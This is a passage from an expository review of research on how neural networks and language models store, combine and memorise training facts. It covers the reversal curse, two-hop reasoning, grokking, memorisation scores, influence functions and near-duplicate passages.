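The first-step result is in the expected direction, but 33% is what guessing among three branches would give, and the frozen model had reached 100% earlier in training. The 60% figure may also be easier to achieve than it looks, because the node count fits a tree that branches tenfold at each level. In such a tree, test paths would share links with training paths. Poveda's summary *Geometric Memory* (2026) reports that a larger run, with 1,000 paths, ended early with 100% accuracy on training paths and 0% on test paths. It had completed about 1,200 passes through the data, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues needed a couple of thousand before accuracy rose.

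Poveda also found that the Node2Vec-style codes did not move steadily towards the Laplacian's patterns, but measured alignment differently from the original study. These results are not strong evidence for or against the original findings, because Poveda did not test the large graphs on which those findings are based.

### From graphs to words

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of links, but researchers can count how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use these counts to predict how words are arranged in a model. They start with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn a code for each word from these counts alone. Earlier work had shown that the codes follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

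Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The entry is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that meet three times as often, and −2 for words that never meet. As in the graph experiments, leading eigenvectors of a table of pairs determine the codes.

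For the months of the year, Karkada and colleagues found that the entry depends almost entirely on how far apart two months are in the calendar. They prove that the codes must then follow sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest pair of waves places the months on a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives a curve with ripples. These shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal codes of a large language model.

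In their most relevant test for stored relations, Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. The months' codes still formed a circle, provided they had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the time of year. December and January, for example, can end up close together because both occur near "snow", much as a and c in the chain are close because both are linked to b.

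This is good evidence that codes learned from ordinary language can hold a relation that no single sentence states. It is less puzzling than the graph result, though, because thousands of words carry information about the seasons, so a few shared directions summarise the data far more briefly than a table of pairs would. The path-star graph had no such redundancy. For large language models, the evidence is also only that the predicted and observed shapes match, which doesn't establish that the models use the circle to answer questions about months.

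*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to categories and subcategories. It finds that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two concepts in a hierarchy, and derives codes that separate broad groups first and finer ones later. Small random fluctuations in the counts blur this arrangement but do not destroy it.

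However, organised codes don't always contain unstated relations. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses "geometric" for a different arrangement, in which a subject's code is the sum of vectors for its attributes. For example, the code for France would include one vector for its capital and another for its currency, and a small network would pick out the one needed to answer a question. The paper proves that for N subjects with R attributes each, a number of dimensions proportional to R log N is enough. For a million subjects with ten attributes each, that is about 200 dimensions, ignoring constants.

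The facts in that proof are random, so the codes store many stated facts in superposition but no information about how the subjects relate to each other. A small transformer trained by gradient descent learned this arrangement, and interventions on the codes confirmed how the network selected an attribute. In pretrained language models, the evidence for the same mechanism is only correlational.

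## Experiments on combining facts learned separately

Most tests for stored relations in language models use questions that depend on two or more facts from separate training examples. The model must answer without writing anything first, because otherwise it could write out one fact and use it to look up the next.

Putting the facts in the prompt also changes the task, because attention can then compare the statements directly, whereas facts from training affect the answer only through the weights. Which version is harder depends on the model. Large language models can combine facts in a prompt that they fail to combine after training on them, while some small transformers combine facts learned in training but fail when the facts are in the prompt.

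### The reversal curse

The simplest test is to reverse a single fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts about celebrities. In one group of 30 facts, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of [film]". In another group, the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, with 175 billion weights, on new questions.

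| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the name had come before the description in training, a model given the description did not assign the correct name even a slightly higher probability than a random one. Experiments with smaller models, a model from another family and a much larger set of facts gave the same result.

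The matrix memories described earlier have the same limitation. In a matrix that stores one pair, looking up the value v returns v again, scaled by the usually tiny overlap between the codes for k and v, rather than the key k. Someone with the weights could recover k by swapping the matrix's rows and columns and multiplying by v, but the network never does that calculation. *DiffER* (2026) describes this kind of explanation, in which parts of a transformer act as one-way tables. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of it for a simplified model, where training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for reverse questions at zero.

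Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in training. GPT-4 could easily reverse the forward statement when it was in the prompt. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* argues more generally that flexible reuse of knowledge may require recalling specific experiences. A model that could retrieve the original sentence into its prompt could then reverse it easily.

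A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" may not follow from "A is B". For example, "a whale is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a whale. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description fits only one person.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on text in both directions, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact, did far better on reversed questions. This is good evidence that the direction of the training text matters. But the method supplies the reverse order during training, so the model no longer has to infer it.

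### Two-hop questions

To answer a two-hop question, a model must use one fact to find the subject of another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They further trained four language models on both facts from every chain, in separate documents. For 450 chains, they included two-hop questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without the intermediate step, to teach the models to combine facts. They used the other 243 chains for testing. With 30 paraphrases of each fact and each version of the two-hop questions, the training set had 68,580 questions and answers.

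All four models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts. They did well on the test chains when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer without writing it out. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the correct answers was about the same as on answers shuffled between questions, so there was no sign of partial knowledge.

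Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in Llama. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the network has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. So they trained the first kind of fact into the early layers and the second kind into later ones, but accuracy did not improve. They also added a penalty that pushed a middle layer to represent Hay whenever the question described her. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

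Llama did answer some questions correctly when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. Neither result shows that the weights combined facts from separate training examples, because the two facts appeared together in both cases.

The third change is more informative. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama only invented first facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. The second facts, such as who created that language, were real ones Llama had already learned, so no document could have linked the invented person to the real creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. It therefore combined roughly a third of the pairs for which it could recall both facts.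 This shows that a language model can join separately learned facts in its weights, although not reliably.

It is hard to tell whether a model has combined real facts, because its training text may contain the answer or both facts together. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) notes that earlier tests did not control for such co-occurrence. Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models still answered real two-hop questions better when they wrote out the steps, although the gap might be shrinking with model size. Recent papers, including *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), still describe such tasks as difficult for standard transformers. But the controlled tests above used models from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracies are a poor guide to the frontier models of 2026.

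### Two-hop inference after long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer from scratch that did learn to answer two-hop questions, but only long after it had fitted its training data. They generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, with one token for each entity and relation. The training set contained every fact, but 5% of the facts appeared only on their own. It also contained two-hop statements built from the other 95%, about 7.2 for each of those facts.

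The network fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point its accuracy on new two-hop questions had not exceeded 9.2%, even when both facts had appeared in other two-hop statements. Accuracy on these questions then rose to nearly 100% over about 50 times as many steps. On questions about facts the network had only seen alone, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

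To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with those from a different question and checked the effect on the answer. After long training, the lower layers found the intermediate entity and the upper layers used it to look up the answer. Before that, the network had probably stored each two-hop statement separately. The later solution is the case from the first section, where a network works out a relation on demand from two stored facts. Long training therefore improved the answers, but the network apparently stored less of the relations themselves.

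The saving in storage may explain the switch. Memorising everything takes about 314,000 entries (40,000 facts and 274,000 two-hop statements), whereas two copies of every fact take only 80,000. But the network can't have switched for lack of capacity. At about 11 bits per entry, the full list needs roughly 3.4 million bits. The network had about 57 million weights, not counting its token codes, and could hold over 110 million bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per weight. Weight decay might favour the smaller solution instead, since changing its strength changed the speed of the switch as Wang and colleagues expected.

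The ratio of two-hop statements to facts also mattered. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the data at a fixed ratio did not have this effect. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studies transformers that reuse the same layers, and also finds that the reasoning path can form without grokking. It adds that a network that groks does not necessarily use that path.

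Wang and colleagues' account also explains why models cannot combine facts they have seen only alone. The upper layers need their own copy of a fact to use it as the second step, but training does not lead the model to store one there unless the fact has already been used that way. This fits Balesni and colleagues' results well. Their test chains contained only facts that the models had never used in a two-hop question. In their successful experiment, the second fact came from pretraining, where it might already have been used as a second step.

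Training the second facts into later layers should then have helped, but it didn't. Balesni and colleagues suggest another obstacle. The code for Hay as an answer may differ from the code for Hay as the subject of a question. The first lookup would then produce something the second can't use, even if both facts are in suitable layers. They did not test this. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) offers some support. It presents individual facts in the position the second lookup uses, and reports that small GPT-2-like models can then combine facts they were trained on only separately.

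### Comparisons and values that nobody stated

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same kind of network on the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as age, and on statements about which of two entities was older. After long training, the network could also compare entities whose ages it had seen only as separate facts. Looking up one age doesn't depend on looking up the other, so both lookups can take place in the lower layers, and the network doesn't need a second copy of the facts.

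In a harder version, they left out the ages of some entities and gave only comparisons with entities of known age. For example, if ages are whole numbers and Dana is older than a 6-year-old but younger than an 8-year-old, she must be 7. The network compared pairs of such entities with 99.3% accuracy, where guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large models of the time, scored at most 37.3% with the relevant facts in their prompts.

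Wang and colleagues found correct values inside the small network for most of the entities whose ages were never stated in the training data. This is stronger evidence for the relation claim than the two-hop result. The question contained only names and an attribute, so the values must have come from the weights. The network might in principle have worked them out from stored comparisons each time, but each entity had more than 50 comparisons, so a single stored value is a simpler explanation.

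### Inferring a hidden city

Language models can also infer values from ordinary sentences. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five hidden cities, which were given names such as "City 50337". Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so no single distance was enough to identify it. When asked which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It also gave 57% probability to the right local food in multiple-choice questions where the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

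Other tasks ruled out some simple explanations. In one, the model saw only individual flips of biased coins. Its later answers about the coins' biases were unreliable, but they still distinguished models trained on a 70% coin from those trained on an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases. Telling these biases apart with 90% confidence requires at least 122 flips, so no small group of examples could contain the answer. In another task, the model learned the outputs of a mixture of two unnamed functions. It identified the two functions more often than the baseline, though still poorly.

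Treutlein and colleagues argue that the model stored the hidden value rather than working it out when asked. GPT-3.5 did worse when they put training examples in the prompt instead of training on them, and it failed completely on the cities and coins. If it can't infer the city from examples in the prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling them. The comparison is not quite fair, since the prompts held at most 200 examples, but going from 10 to 200 made little difference.

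Training rewards combining facts in the cities task but not in the two-hop task. Giving City 50337 a code similar to the one for Paris reduces the error on thousands of distances at once, and also makes the city's country and food available. In the two-hop task, connecting Russ with Showing does not help the model learn that Russ's spouse is Hay. This is an interpretation, since Treutlein and colleagues did not look inside the models.

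### Transitive inference

People told that A is bigger than B and that B is bigger than C usually infer that A is bigger than C. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference in a two-layer transformer, using seven images of handwritten characters ranked in a fixed order. The transformer learned which image ranked higher in each neighbouring pair. It then did better than chance on all the other pairs, and best on those furthest apart.

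The linear model from the first section shows how this can happen. Represent "A against B" as (1, −1, 0) and "B against C" as (0, 1, −1), each with target 1. Training from zero gives

w = 1·(1, −1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, −1) = (1, 0, −1)

Each item now has a rank. The output for "A against C", or (1, 0, −1), is 2, with 1 coming from each training example. This is stronger than the output for either neighbouring pair, as in the transformer. The sum over training examples therefore contains a relation that is not in any single example, although this depends largely on how the inputs are written. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) similarly analyses transitive inference in a simplified transformer by writing its weights as combinations of training samples.

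A second transformer received a new random order of items in every prompt, so it could not store the order in its weights. When trained only on neighbouring pairs, it learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. It showed no transitive inference beyond recognising the items at the two ends. The same architecture could do the task after training on distant pairs, or after training on linear regression problems in its prompts, so a lack of capacity did not cause the failure.

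Geerts and colleagues stress that transitive answers here show a bias rather than a capability as such, because the neighbouring pairs do not determine the answers for the other pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. A network that gives every item a rank would get the last pair wrong unless training corrected it.

### How a shared fact produces a false one

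The same tendency can cause false associations between people. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, study a training set that states three facts: Alice lives in Paris, Alice codes in Java, and Raul lives in Paris. A model may then conclude that Raul codes in Java. Write 1 for each stated fact and x for the unstated one:

| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
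| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

If every entry has its own weight and all weights start at zero, training leaves x at zero. Now suppose the model factorises the table, giving each person and each answer a code and computing each entry as the dot product of the two codes. If each code is a single number, the three stated facts force x to be 1. For instance, all four codes could be 1.

Longer codes would allow x to take any value, but training tends towards solutions with small weights. Measured by half the sum of the squares of all the code entries, the smallest possible weights come to 2 with x = 1 and √5, or about 2.24, with x = 0. The table with the smallest weights therefore gives Raul Java at full strength. The arithmetic is the same if "speaks French" replaces "codes in Java", but the inference is then reasonable.

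Huang and colleagues prove a more general result for a transformer with one attention layer. Suppose that in each group of people who share a fact, training includes the second fact for one person but not for the other four. In the factorised model, the correct second answer for those four has a margin of at least 0.5 over every wrong one, compared with at least 1 for stated facts. If the two factors are merged into a single matrix, the margin over other answers of the same kind is zero. Both versions can represent the same tables, so the difference comes from training. When Huang and colleagues trained them on 80 people in groups of four, both fitted the stated facts, but only the factorised one predicted the missing answers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a similar contrast in their graph experiments between trainable codes and a single matrix over frozen ones.

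They then fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about invented people. The training data included the first fact for every person and the second fact for 20% of them. For the other 80%, they recorded how the answer implied by the pattern ranked among ten candidates, with 0 meaning first place.

| Pair of facts | Average rank, range over five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 to 0.13 |
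| City and a wrong language | 0.19 to 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 to 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 to 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 to 1.28 |

Half of the candidates were answers of the wrong kind. A model that had learned only the right kind of answer, such as a colour, would average 2, so some of the false associations were weak or absent. Others were nearly as strong as the correct inferences. Huang and colleagues' claim that one mechanism produces both the false associations and the correct inferences is therefore plausible, but they altered the factorisation only in the small transformer. Their proof also holds fixed the model's attention to the person and the relation.

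### What decides the outcome

Comparing these studies' headline accuracies is not very useful because the studies differ in so many ways. Experiments that changed one thing at a time give better evidence.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Direction of the statements | Tested: Berglund and colleagues found accuracy near zero in the reverse order |
| Varied wording | Partly tested: 30 paraphrases per fact did not prevent the reversal or two-hop failures |
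| Use of a fact in other two-hop statements | Tested by Wang and colleagues: necessary in their standard transformer |
| Longer training | Tested by Wang and colleagues: helped only with facts that met the previous condition |
| One fact from pretraining | Partly tested by Balesni and colleagues: about 20% accuracy, but for unknown reasons |
| Factorised weights | Tested by Huang and colleagues in a one-layer transformer only |
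| Pretrained or from-scratch model | No matched comparison |
| Symbolic or natural text | No matched comparison |

Balesni and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments, learning rate, number of passes and paraphrasing did not explain why one natural fact helped. The last two rows of the table are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on symbols, while Balesni and colleagues used pretrained models and English sentences, yet both found the same failure with facts that training had never combined. Neither difference is therefore likely to explain the failure on its own.

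Each success also involved a hidden value that helps to fit many training examples, such as a rank for each image, a location for City 50337 or a shared code for people in Paris. The unstated answers follow from these values. The facts in the two-hop and reversal tests were arbitrary, so no such value was available. This would explain why models can infer a city from thousands of distances but fail to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse. If so, we should also expect false inferences wherever a value that helps to fit the training examples is wrong. A direct test would keep the model, the wording and the amount of training fixed and vary only how much of the data a single hidden value could account for.

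## Studies that trace predictions to examples or edit the weights

Domingos's sum gives every training example a share of a trained network's output, but an example can have a large share even if retraining without it would leave the output unchanged. In the earlier linear model with weights (2, 1), the training examples (1, 0) and (1, 1) each contribute 1 to the output of 2 for the query (1, 0). Retraining from zero without (1, 1) gives the weights (2, 0), and the output is still 2 because the remaining example now supplies all of it. For the query (0, 1), leaving out (1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0.

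This leave-out test shows whether a prediction depends causally on an example, which the sum cannot show because the examples affect one another's contributions during training. Neither method shows where in the weights the network stores what it learned from an example. To investigate that, researchers remove or change parts of the weights and measure which abilities get worse.

### Scoring how far a network has memorised a label

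Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turns the leave-out test into a score for each training example:

memorisation of example i = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

The probabilities are over the random elements of training, such as the initial weights. Suppose that 98 of 100 networks trained on an oddly angled photograph of a bobsled label it correctly, but only 20 of 100 trained without it do. Its score is then 0.78. If the figures for an ordinary photograph of a bobsled are 99 and 97, its score is 0.02.

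The average score over examples and random draws of the training set equals the generalisation gap. The accuracies Zhang and colleagues reported for the small Inception network therefore imply an average score of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

A high score shows that the network had to train on the example to label it correctly. The picture may still be impossible to recover, because the network might have kept only enough detail to recognise it.

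### Why rare examples matter

Feldman uses the score to ask whether a classifier has to memorise to predict well. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few of them common and many rare. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. He assumes that a classifier often can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has been trained on at least one member.

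A training set of n pictures will contain many that are the only example of their subpopulation. If a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all pictures, ignoring its one example adds about 1/n to the error rate. If the subpopulation is far rarer, ignoring the example adds almost nothing. One picture isn't enough to determine which case applies, and it may not be enough to determine whether the label is a mistake. A learner therefore has to memorise all of these single examples to avoid missing the useful ones.

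Feldman works through a case with n = 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with α = 1. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. The expected error rises by at least 0.47/n for each of these examples that the learner fails to fit. A learner that fits none of them well is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner, whose error would be about 15% in a ten-class problem.

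Cabannes and colleagues found that the best small memory leaves out most rare items. This is compatible with Feldman's result because the memory they studied is too small to hold every item, whereas Feldman's model puts no limit on storage.

He also cites results from differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained model and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. Models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without this limit. This is weak support for the theory, because private training also adds noise, which can interfere with learning common patterns.

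### Testing the argument on image classifiers

Estimating the scores by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed only thousands per dataset because they used the same networks to score every picture. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the data. Any given ImageNet picture was therefore in the training sets of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on that picture gives its score with a standard error of roughly 0.02.

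About 32% of the ImageNet pictures scored at least 0.3. High-scoring pictures were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing that 32% from the training set reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen pictures reduced it by about 2.6.

The long-tail theory also predicts that a memorised picture should mainly help with the few test pictures that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class. The training picture needed a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of a correct answer on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

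| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The removed pictures had therefore contributed almost nothing to accuracy on the rest of the test set. On the paired test pictures, the network behaved much like the one-nearest-neighbour rule, even though it also used features shared by many pictures.

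### How large is the benefit?

The pairs are convincing evidence that some correct answers depend on a single training picture. The overall benefit of memorising is harder to judge. On ImageNet, removing the memorised pictures lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than removing random ones. Feldman and Zhang also found that influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which they regard as artefacts of how the datasets were collected. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

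A further limitation of the CIFAR-100 result is that Feldman and Zhang chose the training pictures because they helped with particular pictures in the test set, then measured the loss on the same test set. Those training pictures would probably help less on a fresh test set, although other memorised pictures might help.

A high memorisation score also doesn't show that an example is useful. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that mislabelled and low-quality examples score as highly as rare examples that help with a test picture. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), finds it unclear how far the theoretical case for memorising extends to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that counting only similar test pictures misses a benefit,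 because a network may also combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

### Influence functions

Training thousands of networks is affordable for small image classifiers but not for large language models. An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out an example from a single trained model. When training has settled, the gradients of all the examples' losses cancel out. Removing example i upsets this balance, and the weights would have to move to restore it. To a first approximation, they move by

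change in w ≈ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the removed example's loss and H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the total gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the estimated change in the output. Like a term in Domingos's sum, the result compares the gradients of two inputs, but it uses only the final weights and corrects for how strongly the other examples hold those weights in place.

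If a model outputs its single weight for every input, training it with half the squared error on the targets 1, 2 and 6 sets the weight to their mean, 3. Retraining without the 6 would give 1.5. The influence function estimates this change by dividing the removed example's gradient, 3 − 6 = −3, by the total curvature, 3, which predicts a shift of −1, to 2. The estimated shift is too small because the curvature still includes the removed example. With 1,000 examples, it would be too small by only about 0.1%.

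Influence functions are harder to apply to deep networks. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Training also often stops before the gradients cancel, and a retrained network may end up with quite different weights. Feldman and Zhang preferred their own method partly because it makes no assumptions about the model. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) used influence functions to test the long-tail theory on language tasks.

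*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The influence on a typical output was spread over many training passages. In smaller models the most influential passages tended to share words with the output, whereas in larger models they more often shared its meaning, sometimes across languages. Influence fell to almost nothing when a passage had the key phrases in the opposite order, which fits the reversal curse. These results are estimates, and retraining models of that size to check many of them would be impractical.

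### Near-copies of the same passage

A test that leaves out one example can miss memorisation if the training data contains other copies of the example or similar passages. If a passage occurs twice, removing one copy may change the model's predictions very little, so both copies get a low score even if the model can recite the passage.

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) measured how much such near-copies contribute. The researchers generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and hid ten versions of each passage in a book, one exact and nine with some tokens replaced. They further trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights on these books, then tested how well its loss distinguished the 100 passages from 100 similar ones it had not seen. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, ten exact copies gave 0.90 and a single copy 0.59. With four tokens replaced in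 each near-copy, the score was 0.87, and with 32 replaced it was still 0.68.

Their later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), expresses the value of a near-copy as a fraction of an exact copy. They repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies and found the number that gave the same detection score as the near-copies. The table gives results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights.

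| Change to the 100-token passage | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the training data | 0.48 |
| 10-token pieces shuffled, reversing the order of half of all token pairs | 0.44 |
| 10-token pieces scattered separately through the training data | 0.31 |

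The model gained more when the fragments appeared together than when they were scattered, even if they were in the wrong order or had random tokens between them. It had therefore learned something about which fragments belong together, beyond the fragments themselves. Replacing tokens gave similar results in three other models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

The near-copies' effect came mainly from shared wording. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised a near-copy's value only from 0.54 to 0.65 of an exact copy. Paraphrases by three language models were worth 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34, and paraphrases that kept more four-token phrases from the original were worth more. Even the best paraphrases were worth less than copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which were worth 0.43.

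Shilov and colleagues decided by coin flip which passages to insert, so their experiment shows that each group of near-copies has a causal effect as a whole. Their main measure only detects whether a passage was in the training data, but near-copies had a similar effect on approximate extraction. They used small, already trained models and only trained them further on the altered text, so they leave open whether meaning matters more in larger models trained from scratch. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that it might, although they studied influence on outputs in general, not the recall of particular passages.

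Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. From a scan of 5% of the data, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share a template but differ in the name and a few details. Removing every repeated run of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits.

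For text like this, the contributions of thousands of similar passages add up in the weights, as we would expect from Domingos's sum when inputs have similar gradients. The model can reproduce the common wording without depending on any one passage, so it makes little sense to ask which single example it has stored. This supports the relation claim only in its weak sense, because shared wording is a form of similarity.

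### Patterns and cues in memorisation

The order in which models memorise their training data also suggests that they use shared patterns. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) followed transformers through many passes over mixed datasets and found that they memorised different parts of the data in distinct bursts and in a consistent order. Easily learned patterns tended to help on unseen data, while more complex ones did not. If the data had weak patterns or none, larger models sometimes memorised it later than smaller ones, which Panwar and colleagues call overthinking. The timing fits their view that models look for patterns as they memorise, but it doesn't show which earlier examples made a later one easier to store.

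Larger models usually memorise faster. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found that, among language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, the larger ones needed fewer training passes through Wikipedia text to predict 90% of its tokens correctly. Every correct token counted as memorised, including those a model could have predicted without seeing the passage. The models memorised nouns and numbers before verbs and adjectives, perhaps because nouns and numbers help to identify a passage. Putting a unique number at the start of each training example sped up memorisation.

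In his master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) develops this into an account of recall as finding the right cue. He proposes that a model memorises a sequence quickly if a few earlier tokens are enough to determine how it continues. On artificial data, the number of tokens needed predicted the order of memorisation, and under some conditions models memorised random sequences faster than ordinary language. Similar changes to English text had no detectable effect, which he attributes to the many other cues in ordinary text.

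Memorising may be a skill that a network learns. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that transformers trained on large sets of random binary sequences then memorised new random sequences faster. Even a single-layer model could store a 100-bit sequence after a few repetitions. The sequences had no content in common, so the earlier training must have improved the way the model stores or retrieves sequences. Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models memorised random data faster, which is hard to reconcile with overthinking. The two groups used different data, but neither result explains the other.

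If many sequences share the mechanisms used for recall, we shouldn't expect each memorised passage to have its own isolated set of weights. Editing the weights to remove memorised text might also damage other abilities.

### Separating memorised text by the curvature of the loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested how far memorisation and reasoning can be separated. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorised example tends to have high curvature, because small changes to the weights can spoil an exact match.

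Averaging the curvature over many examples reverses this pattern. Suppose moving the weights in one direction affects all 1,000 examples, with a curvature of 1 for each, so the average is 1. Moving them in another direction affects only one memorised example, with a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.1 and the direction looks flatter. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected the flattest directions to hold most of the material specific to individual examples.

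To find these directions, they recorded the activations entering each weight matrix in some of the MLPs and the gradients coming back to it. For each matrix they then calculated two sets of eigenvectors, v₁, v₂ and so on for the activations and u₁, u₂ and so on for the gradients. These give another way to write the matrix as a sum:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢ · Wvⱼ

Each term's estimated curvature is the product of its gradient eigenvalue and its activation eigenvalue. The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature terms to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. If the gradient eigenvalues are 3 and 1 and the activation eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. These add up to 20, so keeping 60% of the curvature means keeping only the first term. Unlike the terms in Domingos's sum, none of these terms corresponds to a particular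 training example.

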